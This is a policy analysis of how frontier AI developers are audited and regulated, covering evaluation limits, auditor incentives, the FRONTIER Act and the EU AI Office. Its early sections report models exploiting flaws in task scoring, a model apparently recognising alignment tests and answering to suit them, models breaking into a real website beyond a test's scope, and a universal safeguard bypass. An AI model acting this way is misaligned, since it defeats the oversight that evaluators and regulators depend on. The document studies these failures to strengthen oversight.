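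Test results also depend on how many tokens the model can use. In one set of AISI hacking tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. Such a result is a minimum, because the model might do better with more tokens. OpenAI therefore recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. A model that breaks into a network only once in 20 attempts could still be dangerous, because at $50 per attempt each successful break-in would cost a criminal about $1,000 on average.

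Tests of safeguards have the same problem. AISI's experts found one way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. They then built a harness that applied the method automatically throughout long tasks. An evaluator who typed in a few forbidden questions and recorded the refusals would have judged the safeguards to be much stronger.

In its guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring a model's greatest ability, comparing models or testing safeguards, because each needs a different set-up. It also asks them to use its own coding tool, Codex, as a minimum when testing its models' abilities. OpenAI has an interest in how others test its products, but following this advice would generally make dangerous abilities easier to find.

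Scores can also be too high. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a person would need to do them. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. If a framework required extra safeguards at eight hours, the reviewers' judgement would have decided whether the developer needed them.

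### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. Apollo Research checked GPT-5.5 for this by creating situations in which a high score might lead the developer to remove some of the model's knowledge or block its release. A model could try to avoid those outcomes by giving wrong answers on purpose. GPT-5.5 answered almost every question correctly, which on its own would be reassuring.

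But its reasoning traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment in 52 per cent of these cases, and in none of a set of comparison cases. The correct answers could mean that the model doesn't underperform on purpose, or that it recognised a test of honesty and gave the answers that such a test rewards. More tests of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

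An auditor can make tests harder for a model to recognise, or can compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use. The second method requires much more access than an ordinary customer has. Without the reasoning traces, Apollo would have seen a nearly perfect score and had little reason to doubt it.

### Findings that go out of date

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer can change the risk without changing the model's parameters, by connecting the model to a new tool, loosening a filter or sending some requests to a different model. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change.

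The FRONTIER Act includes a partial version of this idea. An IVO would have seven days to issue a supplemental report after determining that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid. It would first have to learn about the change, so its continuing access would matter more than the deadline. Illinois's annual audit has no such requirement. A developer could replace its main model a week after the auditor finished, and the auditor might not examine the new one for a year.

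Tests also become outdated quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, but by November GPT-6.2 Astra was consistently succeeding.

### Errors in the tests themselves

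Evaluators' mistakes can lead to incidents when the models they test are capable. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the limits of hacking tests run by two outside evaluators. Irregular had intended to keep its test offline, but a configuration error connected it to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one. AISI had allowed internet access to make its test more realistic, but had not told the models how they were allowed to use it. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model.

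AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. It built the test network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The models started without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the part of the network that held a fictional company's research. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

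An error in the network's set-up let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, although they still had no passwords. AISI's own review had missed the error.

Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate is above about 78 per cent, but only for the network as AISI configured it. The result is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a small, hardened network from a foothold inside it. An IVO could not use the test to determine how often the model would have gained that foothold by itself, which is unknown.

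Other conditions made the attack easier, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, one Windows security feature was off, and no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. But better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could have improved the models' results, and AISI regards the abilities it measured as a minimum.

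Readers can make these distinctions because AISI published the error and the test conditions. In Illinois, an auditor must also explain its methodology in its report, but the developer may redact details from the public copy to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets. For the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test models from starting positions outside and inside the network.

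## Who licenses, chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access and good tests may still write a misleading report if an honest one would lose it a client. Under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do in most industries that use outside auditors. An auditor that finds fault may not be hired again, and a reputation for leniency may attract new clients.

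Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for another five years. The auditor then discovers a serious breach of the developer's framework. Reporting it would raise the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, an expected loss of $2.5 million. If the auditor stays quiet and the regulator finds out, the auditor loses a licence worth $20 million in future profits. Staying quiet is therefore more profitable if the chance of discovery is below 12.5 per cent ($2.5 million divided by $20 million).

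A regulator can check auditors' work, which makes dishonest audits more likely to be discovered. It can also stop the developer from replacing the auditor, so that the auditor doesn't lose $2.5 million by reporting honestly. The best evidence on both measures comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire outside environmental auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's water and air, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row.

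Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost an auditor about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, continued to hire their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others and paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per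 audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of the readings wrongly showed a factory within the legal limit, many of them just under it. The new arrangement reduced these false passes by 80 per cent.

The factories' emissions then fell by 28 per cent, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the experimenters belong. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator punished most harshly. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

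Some audit firms worked in both halves of the experiment at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories the researchers had assigned them to. So the experiment worked by changing the incentives of the same firms, rather than merely by attracting more honest ones.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise that comparison. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat visits would achieve little if auditors still won contracts by being lenient, as would assigning auditors at random if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements.

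In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide. Software now matches auditors with factories, which pay a fixed price. J-PAL does not mention repeat visits or accuracy bonuses when describing the permanent system, so the experiment's results may not fully carry over.

They may carry over even less well to AI. A second laboratory can measure the same waste water and get nearly the same number, and a second AI auditor can likewise rerun a hacking test or look for a missing signature. But two honest experts may disagree about whether a framework reduces risk enough, so a bonus for agreeing with the second expert could encourage auditors to guess the prevailing opinion. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, far more than frontier AI has.

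Even so, the experiment gives legislators reason not to rely on certification and rotation alone, since Gujarat had both and its auditors still filed false reports.

### Accountants and credit-rating agencies

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. At the time, American accounting firms largely reviewed one another's work. Congress ended that arrangement in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

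The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a non-profit corporation that registers the auditors of public companies, inspects their work, and can fine or bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, appoints its members and approves its standards. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so it doesn't need the goodwill of the auditors it inspects. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years.

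Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice from executives to a committee of independent directors, banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made the lead partner on each audit step aside after five years. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

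The PCAOB still finds many poor audits. Its inspectors concluded that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. They pick riskier audits to review, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A weak audit also doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong.

Auditors evidently take the inspections seriously. Senior staff at KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from a former PCAOB employee the firm had hired. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The case shows why firms should not know in advance which audits will be inspected, and why regulators may want a waiting period before inspectors can join a firm they used to inspect.

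Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, had less supervision. The company or bank that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis. House prices fell further than most people expected, so the downgrades don't prove bias. Duflo and colleagues cite a more direct test, which compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The difference between their ratings was larger where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

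In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain new securities. The final law told the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never put it into practice.

### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensed verifiers for AI comes from an academic proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. They first published it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In a later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they suggest that a government set the result it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Each company in the industry would have to hire one.

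The private regulators would compete on price and efficiency. A regulator whose clients missed the government's target could lose its licence, which is meant to stop regulators from competing on leniency. For self-driving cars, the government might count accidents among each regulator's clients and suspend a regulator whose clients had too many. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to draw investment into monitoring tools that governments are unlikely to build themselves.

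The proposal is harder to apply to catastrophic risk. A government can count car accidents, but if catastrophes are rare, a careless verifier may have as clean a record as a careful one for decades. The government would therefore have to judge verifiers by their methods, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to hire from the private sector.

Frontier AI may also have too few developers to support competing private regulators. Hadfield and Clark warn that an industry of two or three companies could hardly support several. They also expect governments to save effort by supervising five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are only five to ten American frontier developers, so the saving would be small. The better argument for private verifiers in frontier AI is that they can pay specialists more than a government can. A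 verifier could also win more clients by obtaining licences in several countries.

Hadfield and Clark discuss two failures of outside checking. Before 2008, the law shielded credit-rating agencies from liability for their errors, and no government body formally supervised them. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own work and had too little money to supervise it properly. A government that licenses private verifiers still has to pay to supervise them.

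Ball drew on this idea for his voluntary scheme. His main safeguard against lenient verifiers is that if one lost its licence for negligence, all its clients would lose their protection from lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid lax verifiers.

This threat becomes less credible as a verifier grows. A commission might readily revoke the licence of a verifier with one client, but hesitate if the verifier covered four of the five largest developers. Ball calls the measure a blunt instrument and intends it for serious misconduct, so periodic licence reviews would have to deal with ordinary sloppiness.

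### The licence in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Under Secretary 180 days after enactment to write rules for licensing IVOs, the bodies that would assess very large developers.

An applicant would first submit a plan. A hypothetical testing company with 60 employees might propose to assess hacking risk with its own simulated networks and hire a specialist laboratory to assess biological risk. Its plan would have to cover:

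- its tests and methods, and how it would keep them up to date
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer had made them
- the subcontractors it would use
- the qualifications of the people doing the work.

The Under Secretary would then have to find that the company had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The bill does not define independence, but it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest, disclosure of funding, and regular self-audits of an IVO's staff and leaders. These rules could settle some cases, such as an engineer who still owns shares in a former employer. It is harder to decide whether a company can be independent of an industry that provides nearly all its income.

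Many people qualified to audit AI developers have worked for them. The founder of METR, for example, used to work at OpenAI. A ban on former developer staff would exclude much of the available expertise, but without restrictions an assessor might go easy on a company they hoped to join. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves between developers and auditors in both directions. Ball suggests making a verifier's staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off its board, and capping the proportion of its staff who come from the industry.

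The Under Secretary would also have to find every element of the plan adequate to "ensure" that the assessed models reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation. No honest applicant could meet that test if it were read literally, because an assessor can recommend a correction but can't make the developer carry it out. In practice, the Under Secretary would probably judge whether the methods were good enough, with advice from expert panels on particular risks.

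The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence after finding any of the following:

- The plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work.
- A change in its circumstances compromised its independence.
- Models that it had verified failed to reach an acceptable level of mitigation.
- New technology had made its methods obsolete.
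- It had broken its other duties under the Act.

An IVO can lose its licence over an inadequate model even if nobody is harmed. But it has a defence if it warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Suppose its March report finds that criminals could easily get around a model's safeguards, and recommends that the developer verify users' identities and monitor their activity. The developer does neither, and in June criminals use the model to attack a hospital. The IVO would keep its licence if it could show that its recommendations would have been adequate, and that the failure was due to the developer's inaction and not to any deficiency in its own work.

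The defence gives an IVO a good reason to report problems in writing. It could also encourage an IVO to list every conceivable weakness and recommend the most expensive remedy for each, since the IVO would pay for none of them. The Under Secretary could discourage this by requiring IVOs to rank their findings by importance.

Because revocation would be mandatory, an Under Secretary who had licensed only two IVOs might avoid making the finding that triggers it. The licensing rules could allow milder corrective action for lesser failings.

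The bill shields IVOs from most lawsuits, so the main penalty they would face is losing their licence. If an assessed model caused a catastrophe, people could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A company that lost $2 billion of property could not sue it. The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting material facts, but its section on verification sets fines only for developers. Some protection makes sense, since a single claim could bankrupt a small non-profit and few organisations would apply without it.

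A compliance auditor would not need a licence. The bill requires demonstrated competence, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's results. These rules prevent crude corruption, but a developer could still pay the full fee for a critical report and hire a different auditor the next year.

### Choosing and paying

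Governments can separate the choice of an auditor from the payment. The table compares four common combinations.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice | The developer | The developer | The developer can find an auditor with the right expertise | The auditor may fear losing the client |
| Random assignment | The regulator, by lot | The developer, at a fixed price | Leniency wins no contracts | The lot may produce a poor match, and the regulator may set the wrong price |
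| Pooled levy | The regulator or an independent board | All covered developers, through a compulsory fee | No auditor depends on one developer's money | The industry may try to control the fund |
| Public payer | The government | Taxpayers | The auditor needs no money from the industry | Budget cuts or political pressure may weaken the work |

Changing who pays does little if the developer still chooses the auditor. If a levy funded an audit voucher for every developer, auditors would compete for the vouchers, and a lenient one would still attract more clients. In the example at the start of this section, reporting the breach would still cost the auditor $2.5 million. If the regulator chose the auditor, that cost would largely disappear, and even a 2 per cent chance of discovery would give the auditor a reason to report the breach. A developer could still offer a bribe or a future job, so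 the regulator would also have to check some of the auditor's work.

Assigning auditors at random each year would suit frontier AI badly, because an auditor needs months to understand a developer's systems and each new auditor is another outsider with access to the developer's secrets. A regulator could instead pick an auditor at random for a three-year term, choosing only among those with the right skills and no conflict of interest, and not let the developer end the contract early without permission. With only three candidates, the developer might well guess which one would be picked, but it still couldn't reward a lenient auditor with a contract.

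Setting audit fees is harder for AI than for factories. A flat fee worked in Gujarat because the factory audits were similar. Auditing a developer with one model might take a tenth of the work needed for a developer with dozens of models and several internal research systems. A regulator could set hourly rates and approve a budget for each audit, but auditors would then have a reason to work slowly.

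The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, and Congress could extend that fee into a levy that pays for audits. How the levy was divided among developers would matter most to smaller ones. PCAOB fees are only a partial precedent, because they pay for the oversight of auditors and not for the audits themselves.

Britain's AISI is publicly funded, so it has no client to lose. But where developers give access voluntarily, it may still depend on their goodwill. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence, though AISI's budget would remain a political decision, as the aviation regulator's was.

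Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop for a favourable auditor, and a body like the PCAOB to supervise auditors. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI systems or might sell audits, so they stand to gain from greater demand. This is a stronger reason for caution about their case for more auditing than about their proposals for supervising auditors.

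The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's earlier finding, much as the engineering colleges repeated pollution readings in Gujarat. The bill doesn't set a minimum number of these checks or require a different IVO to do them. If the Under Secretary picked 20 per cent of assessments at random and gave them to another IVO, the chance of discovery could be high enough to change how IVOs behave, provided the second IVO could detect the problem.

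If the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning certifies auditors, the companies under audit will help decide who is fit to audit them. That would be less independent than the system American accountants had before 2002, when they reviewed one another. Federal approval of the authority's rules and appointments would reduce the conflict of interest.

### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

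Connecticut has gone further than Illinois with licensed verifiers, but only in a voluntary pilot that isn't specific to frontier models. Section 47 of House Bill 5222 lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs, according to Fathom, a non-profit that promotes them. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal. The IVOs check AI models against the state's standards for reducing risk and preventing harm. A company that passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues it.

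The bill became the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). Connecticut numbers an act before the governor decides whether to sign it, so the number doesn't prove that the act is law. But the University of Connecticut's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) describes the pilot as something the department must now run, so the act is very probably in force.

A university institute will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. The institute may struggle to learn whether verification makes AI safer, because companies with good safeguards are the most likely to volunteer. It could learn more about the verifiers by having two of them independently assess the same products. If one passed most of the products and the other failed most, the state would know that the verifiers were applying different standards.

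Virginia has no such scheme. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed SB 384 and HB 797, but they only direct the state's Technology and Science Commission to study IVOs. Fathom counts Virginia as the first state to advance the model.

### The supply of auditors

No public register lists the organisations that can audit a frontier developer. METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and Irregular have all examined frontier models closely, but mainly to study how the models behave. The large accounting firms know how to examine records and internal controls, and some are acquiring technical expertise. Hadfield and Clark report that in 2024 Deloitte bought Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that Anthropic had hired a year earlier to test whether Anthropic's models could help someone make biological weapons. Perhaps ten private organisations could now do a substantial part of an IVO's work, but none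 has publicly shown that it can do all of it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an accounting firm could, for example, hold the licence and subcontract the hacking tests to Irregular and the deception tests to Apollo Research. The firm would remain responsible for the whole assessment, and its subcontractors would have to meet the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest. Subcontracting would help new IVOs start sooner, but it wouldn't create more specialists. If three IVOs all relied on the same biology laboratory, they could assess only as many developers as that laboratory could handle.

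A small shortage of auditors can create a long queue. Suppose three audit teams can each complete four audits a year, and 15 developers need one every year. The teams finish 12, so three developers are still waiting at the end of the first year and six at the end of the second, which is half a year's work. If the regulator bars one team for poor work, capacity falls to eight audits and the queue grows by seven a year.

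Auditors could respond by raising their prices or choosing the most attractive clients. An extra $5 million would hardly matter to the hypothetical market leader, with its $30 billion in revenue, but it would be 2.5 per cent of the mid-sized developer's $200 million. The market leader could also offer auditors several years of steady work, so smaller developers would probably wait longest unless the regulator assigned auditors or reserved some of their time.

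The bill's first deadline for compliance audits would give a large developer a year from enactment to "retain" an auditor. A signed contract might be enough to meet it, even if the auditor could not start for months. Under that reading, developers would not be penalized for a shortage of auditors they did not cause, but the public would wait longer for the results.

### Europe's shortage of medical-device certifiers

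The European Union has already raised its standards for certifiers and the demand for their work at the same time, in its regulation of medical devices. Before selling most devices of more than low risk in the EU, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has approved. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it.

In 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. The EU then tightened its supervision of notified bodies, and their number fell from around 80 to fewer than 60 over the following years.

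A regulation adopted in 2017 required notified bodies to reapply for approval under stricter rules, and manufacturers to obtain new certificates for devices already on the market. By January 2023, 36 notified bodies had qualified. The European Commission reported that they had received 8,120 applications by October 2022 and issued 1,990 certificates, or about one for every four applications. Getting a certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. More than 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire in the first five months of 2024.

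Hospitals risked losing devices they already used, so in March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. The extension kept devices available but also delayed the stricter checks legislators had wanted after the implant scandal. Manufacturers contributed to the delay along with the notified bodies, since many applied late or sent incomplete files.

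Frontier AI would need far fewer assessments, because there are perhaps a dozen or two developers, compared with tens of thousands of device certificates to replace. A few new audit teams could therefore make a large difference. But AI assessments are less standardised, and the people who can do them are in demand at the developers. Delays would also have different consequences. A manufacturer generally can't sell a device without a valid certificate, whereas neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act requires a completed audit before a model is released.

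The FRONTIER Act would partly tie its deadline for hiring an IVO to the supply of IVOs. Very large developers would have to hire one within a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO with room for a client. The duty would never begin if no applicant qualified, but if one small IVO qualified, the one-year period would start for every very large developer, even if that IVO could serve only one of them. Congress could avoid this by starting that period only when licensed IVOs had room for all the developers that needed them. It would then need a fallback, such as assessment by a government body, so that a lack of IVOs did not postpone the duty indefinitely.

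The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and independence, and the barriers to new entrants. The first report would be due a year after enactment, about six months after the deadline for the licensing rules. Congress could learn of a shortage from it before the first assessments were due, but probably not in time to train many new assessors.

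## How a regulator reviews the evidence and acts on it

Government officials who receive risk assessments, incident reports and audit findings have to decide whether to accept them, ask for more or intervene. The best evidence of how this works comes from the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, which gained formal powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The FRONTIER Act would create a comparable office in the United States. Some legislators would rather have the government test the models itself.

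### A file at the AI Office

Suppose the mid-sized developer from the earlier examples, with annual revenue of $200 million, sends the AI Office a Model Report on a new coding model. According to the report, outside experts failed to get around the model's safeguards. The report doesn't include how many hours they spent trying.

An official would start by comparing the file with the Code of Practice's list of required contents. A missing document is easy to spot, but it takes some expertise to notice that the hours are missing and that they matter.

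The official would probably raise the question in a technical compliance dialogue, an informal exchange that the Commission calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office has held these dialogues since 2025, when developers already had duties under the Act but the office couldn't yet enforce them. The dialogues work well for honest misunderstandings, but if the developer replies only that the experts had enough time, the office needs a stronger tool.

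Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information by a deadline. In this example, the developer hands over its contract with the experts, along with their logs, which show that two people worked on the safeguards for three days.

The AI Office could then have the model tested. *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, allows it to evaluate a model when documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Before evaluating a model, the office must consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can run the tests itself, or the Commission can appoint outside experts to run them.

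The Commission set out the details in July, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of the tests, since a developer that saw the questions could train its next model to answer them.

When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with model developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify the expert, probably because a ban would exclude most of the people who know how to do the work. The developer can object to an expert in writing.

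Suppose the experts get around the safeguards in an afternoon. Under Article 93, the Commission can order the developer to comply with the Act or reduce the risk. In an extreme case, it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the developer offers to verify the identity of anyone who uses the model for security work, the Commission could make that promise legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

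The Commission can also fine a developer that broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *Article 101*, as published by the European Commission. The same maximum applies to a developer that withholds documents, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model, even if the model turns out to be safe.

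For the mid-sized developer, 3 per cent of turnover would be only $6 million, so the higher limit of €15 million would apply. The fixed amount is higher for any company with turnover below €500 million, so the maximum fine is a larger share of revenue for smaller companies. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so the actual fine might be far below the maximum.

Before fining the developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting evidence. The developer can read the documents behind the findings, with confidential passages removed. Normally only its outside lawyers and experts can see the rest of the file without redactions. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

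### When the Commission can't wait

All these steps could take many months. The July regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this only if it has found an apparent breach of the Act and the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

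This leaves two difficulties. A model can be dangerous even if its developer has followed every rule, and the Commission would then have to carry out an evaluation and use Article 93. A developer might also challenge the interim measures in court, because neither of the two articles the regulation implements mentions them.

The Commission's strongest powers also concern models on the market, so they would not easily apply to a model that a developer uses only internally, like the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

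### The AI Office since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One set covered model security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name its recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues.

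The second set is essentially a completeness check. A year after the duty began, dozens of companies had neither published a required document nor talked to the office about it, which suggests that the informal approach had limits.

A developer that ignores one of these requests can be fined, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". Drawing on experience representing such companies, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision before August was very cooperative. In the requests, the AI Office now assumes that developers have used that time to prepare their documents and to work out whether their models carry systemic risk.

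On 11 September, when a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models if necessary. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents before. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' statements. Neither Mätzler nor Mondaq mentions any fine, corrective order or recall so far.

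The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, suggests that fines will take a while. It opened proceedings against the social network X within months of gaining its powers in 2023 but did not fine X until December 2025. Christoph argues that the early proceedings still mattered because platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission was asking questions.

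But the team that enforced the platform law was larger and had colleagues with years of experience in competition cases. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 12 developers with models above the European threshold, so the unit has about three people for each, and more developers have probably crossed the threshold since. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

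The office can get some help from outsiders. The European Commission has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build products on someone else's model. A small team can investigate a specific tip from an engineer much faster than it can find the same problem in hundreds of pages of documents.

### Routine supervision under the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register with the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security each year. They would list their offices, main owners and three contacts, and pay a fee. A large developer that trained or operated a frontier model without registering would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is a small sum for a company that earns billions.

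The fee would cover only the cost of registration. Congress would have to fund everything else the office did, including reading the reports.

The bill would require the Under Secretary to review developers' incident reports and their summaries of the risks from internal use. It does not specify what the office must do with an unfavourable report from an IVO.

The main weakness of the July text is that it gives the Under Secretary little power to make a developer fix weak safeguards. If an IVO finds a developer's safeguards too weak and recommends a stronger filter, the developer must reply, and can be fined $1 million a day for replying late or lying. But the bill sets no fine for leaving the safeguards as they are, and the Under Secretary could order improvements only if the developer had also broken its own framework or the danger was imminent. Trahan's November revision would add a power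 to order corrections, which would bring the bill closer to the EU's Article 93.

| Power | EU AI Office and Commission | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Get documents | Any provider of a general-purpose model | Full IVO reports and supporting material, for very large developers |
| Test a model | Itself or through experts it appoints | By ordering an extra IVO assessment of a very large developer |
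| Order better safeguards | Yes | Only through an emergency order or a court |
| Stop a model | Restrict, withdraw or recall it from the EU market | Suspend its development, release or internal use if the risk is imminent |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

### Emergency orders

If an IVO determined that a model's weak safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

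Suppose the IVO reaches its conclusion on 27 April and refers the matter on 30 April, the last day allowed. On 1 May the Secretary issues a provisional order that suspends the model. Normally the developer gets a chance to fix the problem and to be heard before such an order, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent.

The developer would have until 11 May to ask for a hearing. If it asked on the last day, the Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide by 10 June, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The provisional order could last at most 45 days, until 15 June. By then the Secretary could issue a final order, which would last 90 days, until 13 September if issued on 15 June. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but would have to make a new finding each time.

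No court could review the provisional order until there was a final one, unless the developer claimed the law itself was unconstitutional. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model unavailable for more than six weeks. If the mid-sized developer earned all its revenue from that model, it would lose about $25 million. The Secretary could limit the damage by blocking only the dangerous part of the service, such as hacking tools.

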